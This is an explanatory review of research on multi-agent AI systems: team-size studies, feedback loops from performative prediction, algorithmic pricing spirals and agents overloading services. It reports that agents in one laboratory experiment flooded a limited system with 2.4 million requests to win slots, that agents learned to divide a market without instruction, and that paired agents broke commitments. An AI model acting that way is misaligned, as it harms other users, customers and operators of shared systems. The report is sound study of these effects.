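*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across many kinds of task, which none of Anthropic's three experiments did. It covered nine models, six sets of tasks and four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two. It tested 260 combinations in all. Teams had the same total budget as single agents, about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial.

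| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news. Crafting, by contrast, is a short chain of steps. A single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent had useful work.

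Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This was their most robust result, though it has exceptions, such as the office tasks. The number of agents had no clear effect by itself. In a separate test with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. The software and command-line figures are rough because they come from only 20 tasks each.

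The losses occurred under a fixed token budget. If four agents share 4,800 tokens, each has 1,200 and uses some of them for messages. The study therefore tests whether it helps to divide a given amount of computing power among more agents, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption is about adding computing power to run more copies. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that single agents did as well as teams or better on questions that require several linked facts, when both had equal budgets for reasoning. One explanation is that an agent's message can't contain more information about the answer than the material the agent worked from, and usually contains less.

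When each extra agent brings its own computing power, the results are more mixed. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents raised the total number of completed tasks for most models. But the study's measure of efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, as agents struggled to handle requests and submit work in time. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), which covers teams of one to seven agents on 16 research tasks, larger teams generally did better, although with Qwen3-32B a team of three beat a team of five.

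However, *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on abstract algebra and formal logic problems fell by about 27% when a team running on Llama 3.1 70B grew from one agent to eight. Each step in a proof depends on earlier ones, so conflicting suggestions can easily derail it.

A second agent can also halve the success rate on ordinary programming. In each of 652 tasks, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same codebase. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and a higher limit didn't help, so a shortage of computing power doesn't explain the gap. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about who would change what, and misjudged their partners'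 plans. Talking reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. Each agent also had only its own feature's description, so the pairs faced something like a hidden-profile task.

More agents may add little even when they simply answer the same question and compare notes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculate how many independent agents a team is worth:

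effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* measures how far their answers agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.8, three agents are worth about 1.15 independent ones, and thirty are worth only 1.24. On difficult multiple-choice questions, thirty debating agents gave hardly more variety of answers than one. Agreement is no problem when the answers are right, but debate also did little for accuracy. Agents that reread their own answers came within three percentage points of those that debated, so most of the benefit seems to come from taking a second look.

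In tests mostly on small models, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that only mixing different models raised the ceiling on the effective number. Kim and colleagues found that on web research, mixed teams that debated scored about 2 percentage points higher than teams using only the strongest model, while mixed teams under a coordinator scored about 13 points lower. The two results are compatible, since a weaker model can make a team's answers more varied but less accurate.

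The studies don't agree on a best team size, partly because they measure different things. Wu and colleagues ran 1 to 32 agents on eight web development tasks and found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. But total tokens kept rising with team size, so a single agent built each application with the fewest tokens. Eight agents is best only for minimizing average tokens per agent, and this measurement doesn't cover speed or quality.

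### Which tasks gain, and what newer models have changed

The best predictor of whether a team will help is how much each agent can do without waiting for another's result. Teams are therefore more likely to help with searching code for flaws or researching a company than with crafting or proofs. They are also more likely to help if a single agent often fails at the task, which leaves room to improve, and if someone can check the results before combining them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents checked one another's work, or had a coordinator check it, made about 23% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams that only joined their answers made about 5% more.

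Some of the losses are probably specific to particular generations of models. Kim and colleagues' 260 combinations and Khatua and colleagues' pairs all used models from 2025 or earlier. However, when Kim and colleagues tried additional leading models on web research, much the same kinds of team did best. In Anthropic's experiments of August 2026, Sonnet 5 could merge changes to shared files and Mythos 5 could usually bring out hidden facts, tasks that most of the other models did badly. These are laboratory results for one company's models, and it isn't clear how far they apply to longer projects.

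But better models don't always work better in teams. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group would do. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), some models made progress on the basic task but coordinated poorly, while others coordinated better than their general ability would suggest. As models get better at solving tasks alone, there is also less room for a team to improve on them. If a new model takes a single agent from 35% to 90% on financial analysis, a team can no longer raise the success rate by 81%.

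Amdahl's law applies however good the model is. A model that works twice as fast finishes the 100-hour program in 50 hours, but 5 of those hours can't be split, so a team is still at most ten times as fast as one agent. To raise that limit, someone has to reorganise the job so that more of it can run in parallel. Agents that keep to their own files do this to some extent, but their pieces still have to work together at the end.

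## How agents that adapt to one another make their environment unstable

In most of the team experiments above, the job stayed the same no matter how the agents did it. In a market or on a busy road, agents also respond to one another, and a strategy that worked last week may fail this week because other agents have changed what they do.

### The same action with a different result

The standard mathematical description of a single agent starts with the state of the world, *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, and the next state *s*′ follows with probability

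*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

The agent may not know these probabilities at first, but they stay the same, so it can learn them by trial and error.

When other agents act at the same time, the next state also depends on what they do. Agent *i* therefore faces an average over all the actions the others might take:

*P*ᵢ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵢ) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᵢ, *b*) × *π*(*b* | *s*)

Here *b* is one combination of the other agents' actions, *π*(*b* | *s*) is the probability that they choose it, and the sum is over all combinations. An agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. If the other agents change their policies, *π* changes, and so do the probabilities that agent *i* faces, even if the rules of the environment stay the same.

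For example, suppose a shop releases one discounted pair of running shoes at noon each day. Two shopping agents want the shoes, and if both try at noon, each has an even chance of getting them. If the rival tries on 20% of days, an agent that always tries gets the shoes 90% of the time. If the rival learns to buy at noon and starts trying on 80% of days, the first agent's success rate falls to 60%. With nine rivals that all made the same change, it would fall from about 45% to about 12%.

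When agents adapt to one another, their environment becomes non-stationary. The same action no longer has the same expected result, because other agents have changed what they do. A thousand rivals with fixed habits would not cause this. They would make a pair of shoes hard to get, but an agent would have to learn only once how hard. Crowds of agents can also overload a shop without adapting, but that is a separate problem.

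Many guarantees for single-agent learning depend on fixed probabilities. A typical proof shows that if an agent tries every action often enough, its average results approach the true values. But suppose our agent has tried an action 900 times at a success rate of 90% and 100 times since the rate fell to 60%. Its overall average is 87%, far above the current rate. It could discard the older results, but its estimate would then be less reliable because it would rest on fewer attempts. Meanwhile, the rivals may be responding to the changes our agent makes.

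We could in principle restore fixed probabilities by counting everything the other agents have learned as part of the state, but an agent can rarely observe what the others have learned.

### When a model changes the data it learns from

A single model can also change its own environment. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions performative when they influence what they predict.

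Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model on the latest data. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and each percentage point of risk a bank predicts raises the actual default rate by half a point. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the default rate rises to 18.75%, then 19.4%, and eventually settles at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces results in the same model.

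The bank's forecasts are now accurate, but they have doubled the default rate. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate instead of half a point, the forecasts would keep rising until every borrower defaulted.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition under which repeated retraining settles on one stable model:

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

The sensitivity *ε* is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. A large *γ* keeps the model close to the best fit, but when *β* is large, a small shift in the data can move the model further.

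Each retraining changes the model by at most *εβ*/*γ* times as much as the previous one did. If this factor is 0.5, the changes shrink by at least half each time, as in the bank example. If it is 1 or more, the changes may not shrink. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if any one of their assumptions is dropped.

In one of their examples, retraining never settles because the data jump suddenly instead of shifting gradually. A traffic forecast can behave the same way. If a navigation app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, but if the app predicts a clear road, they all take it and cause a jam. An app that retrains only on the previous day's traffic will therefore be wrong every day.

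### How number alone can stop agents from settling

The bank is one decision-maker. To see what happens with many, suppose a rare pair of shoes would resell for an average of *m* dollars if no agents were involved. Each of *N* identical agents estimates the average price, and its seller lists a pair at that estimate. Buyers treat the listings as evidence of what the shoes are worth, so each estimate pushes up the average price a little:

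average price = *m* + *s* × (sum of all the agents' estimates)

The agents then retrain on the new prices. If they all estimate *x*, the next estimate is *m* + *Nsx*. This settles when *x* = *m* + *Nsx*, so

*x* = *m* / (1 − *Ns*)

provided that *Ns* is below 1. The distance from this price shrinks by a factor of *Ns* in each round. The table uses *m* = $100 and *s* = 0.02, so every dollar in an agent's estimate adds two cents to the average price. These figures are an illustration and don't come from any real market.

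| Agents | *Ns* | Price where they settle | Rounds to cover 99% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | $102 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.20 | $125 | 3 |
| 40 | 0.80 | $500 | 21 |
| 49 | 0.98 | $5,000 | 228 |
| 50 | 1.00 | never | never |

With 50 agents that start at $100, the price rises by $100 every round. With 60, it goes from $100 to $220, $364 and then $537, rising by more each round.

A developer who tested one agent would find that it moved the price by about 2%, which looks harmless. The agent itself doesn't change as more copies join, but 40 of them together raise the price of the shoes to $500, five times what it would be without them. Each agent's estimate of $500 is correct, because the shoes now sell for that much, so an agent that checked its forecasts against actual sales would find no error.

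The result depends on each new agent adding its own influence. If the agents instead shared a fixed amount of influence, *s* would fall as *N* rose. For example, if *s* were always 0.8/*N*, they would settle at $500 whether there were ten agents or a million. Agents that replace other sellers may be closer to sharing a fixed amount, while agents that add new listings, messages or trades may be closer to each adding their own.

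Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, prove a more general result, in which the learners can have different goals and data. Their examples include navigation apps that together determine travel times and ride-hailing companies that forecast demand from the same passengers. Each learner has its own ratio *r* = *εβ*/*γ*, where *ε* now measures how much its data respond to changes in all the learners' models. Retraining settles if

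√(*r*₁² + *r*₂² + … + *r*ₙ²) < 1

If every learner's ratio is 0.1, the left side reaches 1 with 100 learners. In the shoe example, each agent's ratio also rises as others join, and the left side is exactly *Ns*. The condition guarantees that the learners settle. They may still settle if it is broken, but Narang and colleagues warn that a stable outcome may not exist in that case.

### When the agents' influence works against their forecasts

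In the shoe example, high estimates push prices up, which leads to even higher estimates. But drivers who see a forecast of heavy traffic go elsewhere, which reduces traffic. We can model the traffic case by changing the plus sign to a minus.

Suppose 60 routing agents forecast the number of cars per minute on a road, with *m* = 100 and *s* = 0.02 as before. The stable forecast is about 45 cars. If the agents start at 50 and retrain fully on the latest traffic, their forecasts go to 40, 52, 38, 55 and 34, and the swings grow each time. If each agent moves only halfway towards the latest traffic count, the forecasts go from 50 to 45 and then stay very close to the stable value.

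Taking smaller steps doesn't help the shoe sellers in the same way. It can prevent overshooting, but their steps are all in the wrong direction. If 60 of them move only halfway towards each new price, the price still rises without limit, just more slowly.

With 150 or more routing agents, moving halfway is no longer enough, and the agents have to take even smaller steps. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove a similar result for a more realistic learning method, in which agents make small corrections to the weights they give different pieces of information. The agents all predict the same outcome, such as a future price, and their combined influence pushes that outcome away from their predictions. For a given set of agents, sufficiently small corrections lead to a stable result, which in this model is also the best one for the agents as a group. But for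 any fixed size of correction, there are settings in which enough agents, or enough total influence, produce chaos.

Chaos here means that the agents follow fixed rules with no randomness, yet tiny differences in where they start can lead to completely different paths. Piliouras and Yu simulate a case with two pieces of information, where the stable weight on the first is 0.7. With a total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, their formula takes the weight from 0.2 to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39 and 0.98, and it never settles. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.2 to 0.53, 0.65 and 0.68, and approaches 0.7.

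In this case, all the agents start with the same model and learn at the same rate, so they stay identical and overshoot together. Copies of one model that update at the same time would behave similarly. The proof doesn't cover agents that make smaller corrections as more agents join.

### Learning that steadies the system

Agents can also steady a system by learning from its whole history instead of only the latest data. Suppose the navigation app that was wrong every day now predicts the average of all past days, and there is a jam whenever it puts the chance of one at 50% or less. If its first forecast is 0%, the next ones are 100%, 50%, 67%, 50% and 60%. The forecasts get closer and closer to 50%, although there is still a jam every other day.

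Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that this is an example of a general rule. They study "no-regret" algorithms. An algorithm's regret is its total loss so far minus that of the best single model it could have used throughout. It has no regret if its average regret per round falls towards zero. Some common methods have no regret under suitable conditions, including gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its error.

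If every agent uses such an algorithm, the models they have used over time form a stable mixture, meaning that no agent could have reduced its average loss on the data that the agents' models produced by using one fixed model throughout. Farina and Perdomo prove this for any number of agents and any influence on the data, without the condition that Narang and colleagues need.

However, the result applies to the mixture, and each agent's current model may keep changing. The outcome can also be bad. Suppose the 60 shoe sellers can't estimate more than $1,000. Their estimates rise to $1,000 and stay there, because the data imply an even higher price and $1,000 is the closest estimate allowed. The system is stable, but the shoes sell for an average of $1,300, thirteen times what they would cost without the agents. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases, a stable solution can have the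 highest loss of any available.

Evidence from outside the loop helps more. If each of the 60 sellers based half of its estimate on the original $100 value and half on recent sales, the estimates would settle at $250 and the average price at $400. Agents could get outside evidence from production costs or from sales that other agents had not influenced, though such sales may be hard to find if agents do most of the selling.

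### A book about flies for $23 million

In April 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), Eisen reports that used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, while the cheaper of two new copies was listed at $1,730,045.91. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives the other's price as $2,198,177.95.

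Eisen worked out the sellers' rules by watching their prices (quoted in The Register, 2011). Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each rule could make sense on its own. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and charged more because it would have to buy one to fill an order. Against a competitor whose price stayed at $50, profnath would have charged a steady $49.92 and bordeebook a steady $63.53.

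Together, the rules multiplied both prices each day by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The prices therefore rose by about 27% a day and doubled in less than three days. Eisen followed them from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). Ten daily increases take bordeebook's price from $2,198,177.95 to about $23.70 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93. If the loop had started at $35.54, it would have taken about 46 days to reach the price Eisen's laboratory found.

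As in the shoe example, prices rise when the total effect of one round is greater than 1. But here two programs were enough, because each responded strongly to the other. If both sellers had used 0.9983, their prices would have fallen, halving about every 204 days. Prices would stay steady only if the product of the two multipliers were exactly 1, or if something else, such as a minimum price or a person, intervened. In this case, profnath noticed the price on 18 April and lowered it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

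The programs didn't learn anything, since their rules stayed the same. Reacting to each other was enough to change the prices each of them faced. The harm was small, because cheap used copies were still on sale.

### The flash crash of 2010

A similar loop may have contributed to a much larger event on 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied trading records from that day and the three days before it for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

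*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by US regulators, explains how trading programs reacted to one another that day. A large investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. During one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

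Such a loop grows only if each sale causes enough trading. In a made-up example, if every contract the program sold led to 12 contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would sell 9% of 12, or 1.08 contracts, and its sales would grow by 8% a minute. If each contract led to only 10 contracts of trading, its sales would shrink by 10% a minute. A rule that looks cautious can therefore become unstable when other programs react to it.

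The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The pause gave traders time to place new orders, and it didn't require anyone to know what had caused the fall.

People still disagree about the cause. The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the investor's order was a small part of the day's trading. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. In an earlier version of their paper, they concluded that these traders had made the crash worse but had not triggered it. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. However, *The Flash Crash: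 A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) found it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash, and considered the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

If the regulators are right about the selling program and Kirilenko and colleagues are right about the high-frequency traders, the programs may all have worked as intended. Testing each one separately would then probably not have revealed the danger, which came from how they reacted to one another. But the crash happened only once, and nobody can rerun it without the large order or without Sarao's orders.

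### Do language-model agents adapt this much?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, but agents can still adapt to what they read. An agent that finds a competitor's new price or another agent's message in its context may change what it does within seconds. People also change agents' instructions and replace the models they run on. Switching from one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to another shifted demand in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, and would have changed the market for every seller at once.

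Developers may also train later models on data that today's agents have affected. This loop is closer to performative prediction, but it takes much longer.

Laboratory experiments provide evidence that language-model agents respond to one another. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that decided how much to produce learned to divide a market between them without being told to. In other experiments, groups of agents with no central control settled on shared conventions and sometimes developed collective biases that the agents did not show when tested alone.

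These results support the claim that agents adapt to one another more than the claim that adaptation keeps their environment unstable. The agents clearly changed their behaviour in response to others, so each faced a non-stationary environment while the conventions were forming. Their behaviour then settled, which shows that adaptation can make a group more predictable, even if the result is biased or bad for customers.

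Evidence of runaway loops among language-model agents is weaker. The AI Village's scavenger hunt kept growing more ambitious, much as the price kept rising in the shoe example, but this is a single observation. Allouah and colleagues' mock shop shows how one seller can adapt by rewriting its product descriptions, but not what would happen if all its competitors kept rewriting theirs in response.

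In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe how AI agents that trade electricity could follow one another's decisions or make prices chaotic. They developed these scenarios from existing research and did not measure them in a working electricity market.

The theorems are also hard to apply directly. They describe learners that adjust numbers to reduce a known measure of error, while an agent that reads a message may change its plan in ways that no simple formula describes. To calculate something like *Ns*, researchers would have to measure how much one agent's output changes what the others do, and how much of that change feeds back to the first agent. Pierucci and colleagues argue for experiments that vary one feature of the setting at a time, such as which messages agents can see, how much they remember or whether they act in turn. Such experiments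 could also test whether a problem appears only above a certain number of agents.

The agents' total influence probably varies a great deal between settings. Agents account for roughly one dollar in every two thousand spent online, which is likely too little for them to drive prices by themselves, although two badly matched pricing programs could still drive the price of a single product. Their influence could be much larger on a message board or in a codebase where agents write most of what other agents read, and such groups may already be large enough for these loops to matter.

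## How cheap agents overload services and institutions built for people

The sellers' programs in the last section did harm by reacting to each other. Agents can also do harm without adapting, if more of them use a service built for people than it can handle. They also reduce the effort of sending an application, a complaint or a manuscript, so the people who read these can infer less from the fact that someone sent one.

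### A desk near its limit

Imagine an office desk that can handle 100 cases an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the clerk deals with them in order. The average time from arrival to completion, in hours, is

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both in cases per hour.

| Arrivals per hour | Average number of cases at the desk | Average time |
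|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.2 minutes |
| 90 | 9 | 6 minutes |
| 95 | 19 | 12 minutes |
| 99 | 99 | 60 minutes |
| 100 or more | keeps growing | keeps growing |

An average case takes the clerk only 0.6 minutes. At 95 arrivals an hour, an average of 19 cases are already at the desk when a new one arrives, so the new case takes an average of 20 times 0.6 minutes, or 12 minutes, to be finished. Queues form even when the clerk has time for every case, because cases sometimes arrive in clusters and the clerk can't save idle minutes for later. At 110 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by about ten cases an hour.

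Suppose 50 people an hour use the desk, each with one request. If five of them switch to agents that send ten requests each, arrivals rise from 50 to 95 an hour. The average time rises from 1.2 minutes to 12 for everyone, including the 45 people who didn't switch. If a sixth person switches, arrivals reach 104 an hour and the queue keeps growing.

Ten requests per errand may be a low guess. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, the researcher Sandi Besen estimates that a research agent runs about 20 searches to answer one question. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, a person researching a camera might open three or four pages, while an agent can make thousands of requests, because each one costs almost nothing and a wider search improves the answer. These are rough illustrations by people in the industry, not measurements.

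A website can often rent more servers within minutes, so extra requests raise its bills more than they slow it down. An office that needs trained people to decide each case can't expand as quickly, so extra requests are more likely to cause delays.

### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In one of Anthropic's laboratory experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, agents made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

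Anthropic explains only that the agents did this to get their jobs through. To see why it could make sense to each of them, suppose ten agents compete for every free slot, which goes to whichever asks first after it opens. If they all ask once a second, each gets about a tenth of the slots. If one starts asking 30 times a second, it makes 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77% of the slots.

The other nine can win back their share by asking as often. Each agent then gets a tenth of the slots again, but the system has to answer 300 requests a second instead of 10. An agent that went back to asking once a second would get only about 0.4% of the slots, so none has a reason to slow down alone. Answering all these requests may also use capacity that could have run jobs, which would leave every agent worse off than at the start.

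Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though it adds that whether this works depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. The operator could also keep a waiting list and serve agents in order. Agents would then gain nothing by asking more often, unless they learned to join the list many times.

### Effort as a filter

People usually apply for something when they expect to gain more than the application costs them:

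chance of success × value of success > cost of applying

For example, a fund pays $5,000 to every project its reviewers approve. A hundred strong applicants each have a 20% chance of approval, and 900 weak ones each have a 1% chance. An application takes ten hours to write, and applicants value that time at $300. Applying would bring in $1,000 on average for a strong applicant and $50 for a weak one, so only the strong ones apply. The fund receives 100 applications and approves 20.

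Now that an agent can write the application for $3, weak applicants also gain by applying. The fund receives 1,000 applications, only 100 of them strong. Reviewers who read them all do ten times as much reading as before, and approve 20 strong projects and 9 weak ones.

If reviewers have time to read only 150 applications and choose them at random, a strong applicant's chance of approval falls from 20% to 3%. An application is then worth $150 to a strong applicant, less than the $300 it costs to write one by hand, so strong applicants have to use an agent or give up. Weak applicants expect to gain $7.50 from an application that costs them $3, so they keep applying.

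Reviewers of academic papers also used to treat good writing as a filter. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that they took a long, polished manuscript as a sign of months of work and careful thought. One author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing round, and Kostakos concludes that reviewers should mostly ignore the writing. The paper includes no count of submissions, but its argument doesn't depend on many authors behaving badly. Once any author can get good prose from a model, reviewers can't treat it as evidence of effort, even when the author wrote every word.

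The effort of applying used to filter out weak applications, but it also kept out people with good cases who had little time or little practice writing in the required language. Cheap agents help these people apply, so an institution may get more good applications, even though it has to find them among many more bad ones.

Job applications, complaints and legal claims can create the same problem, since one person decides whether to send them and someone else has to read them. Security reports to open-source software projects are a harder case, because even correct reports can overload a project. Anthropic's coordinating agents found 266 flaws in 15 projects, or about 18 per project. If each flaw took a volunteer four hours to check and fix, that one experiment would have created about 70 hours of work for each project. If only a tenth of all reports were genuine and each false one took an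 hour to dismiss, the false reports would add about 160 hours per project. The hours and the share of false reports are invented, but they show why volunteers might want fewer reports even when some are valuable.

### How much web traffic comes from agents

*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of the requests for web pages in June 2026 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. A bot is any automated visitor, and most bots are not agents. Many are crawlers, which collect pages for search engines or to train models.

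Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that bots had passed people online for the first time, although The Indian Express' *Do AI bots now outnumber humans online?* notes that he also called the data "a bit messy". Cloudflare's own review of 2025 casts doubt on the claim, because it put people's share of page requests at 43% at the start of that year and 47% in early December. By that count, bots were already ahead in January 2025, with about the same share as in June 2026.

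Bots' measured share of traffic also depends on which requests are counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare data on all requests, including those for images and other files, and finds that bots made 35.5% of them in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. One likely reason for the lower figure is that a person's browser loads many images and scripts that a bot can skip.

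Traffic from AI agents is small but growing much faster than AI-driven traffic as a whole. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026) gives figures from HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company. The AI-driven traffic HUMAN observed, which includes crawlers, nearly tripled during 2025, and traffic from agents that can navigate and act on websites grew by 7,851%, or about 80-fold. However, the company's chief executive says in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* that agents accounted for about 2% of the traffic it observed. If total traffic stayed the same, agents started at about 0.025%.

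| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All bots, of requests for web pages (Osmonbekov) | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| All bots, of requests of every kind (TechnologyChecker) | July to September 2026 | 35.5% |
| AI bots except Google's main crawler, of requests for web pages (Cloudflare) | 2025 | 4.2% |
| Agents, of all traffic seen by HUMAN Security (MediaPost) | published March 2026 | about 2% |
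| Visits made for a user, of AI crawling (TechnologyChecker) | July to September 2026 | 3.7% |

The last row includes chatbots that fetch a page to answer a question, which is simpler than what most agents do. Cloudflare found that these visits grew more than 15-fold in 2025, but crawling for training was up to 32 times as large at its peak.

More recent figures follow the same pattern. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that DataDome, another bot-detection company, counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents between July and September 2026. Requests from agents that operate a web browser more than quadrupled between August and September, to 58.2 million. That is still less than 1% of DataDome's average monthly count of agent requests, which evidently includes a lot of simple page fetching.

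Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and DataDome all sell protection against bots, so they benefit when website owners worry about automated traffic. They also see different websites and define agents differently. The true share of agents could be lower than they report, but it could also be higher, because an agent that uses an ordinary browser can look like a person.

Public institutions have also begun to receive traffic from agents. In April 2026, HUMAN Security recorded a 254% one-month increase in agent traffic to government services, the fastest growth of any sector it covered, though from a small base.

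These figures count requests, so they don't show whether anyone waited longer. The clearer problem for websites is money, because a site funded by advertising has to serve every request, but only human visitors see its advertisements. According to TechnologyChecker, in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's bots read 988 pages for every visitor that Anthropic's services sent to a website. OpenAI's read 309, and Google's about 5. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, says that human traffic in some of the most heavily crawled categories fell by as much as 40% in less than a year. The report connects the decline to people getting answers from AI instead of visiting sites, which is plausible, but a fall in traffic can have other causes.

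### Reviewers with twice as much to read

Better evidence of overload comes from software companies, where people review code that AI tools help to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

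The company reached its target, and the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. In the simple queue, a desk that was busy more than half the time could not have kept up with twice the load. But average review time rose by only about 12% after a developer began using AI, partly because the company changed what review involved.

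The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. Because the volume of pull requests also grew, these shares imply that the number no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

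Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. Review also teaches developers about one another's code, which a count of reversed changes doesn't measure. The findings come from a single company, which paid for AI tools without limits and had good reason to make them work.

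Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the same bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding coding agents that work interactively with a developer brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But software releases rose by only about 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, while total use of apps did not grow.

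Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still need people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a standard economic formula, with equal weights chosen for illustration, this gives

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The limit works much like Amdahl's law.

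The study doesn't show that reviewers caused the delay, since releasing software also takes design, testing and decisions about what users want. The marketplace result points to a limit that faster review wouldn't remove, which is the time people have to use apps. Because that time is limited, a larger supply mostly means each app gets less attention.

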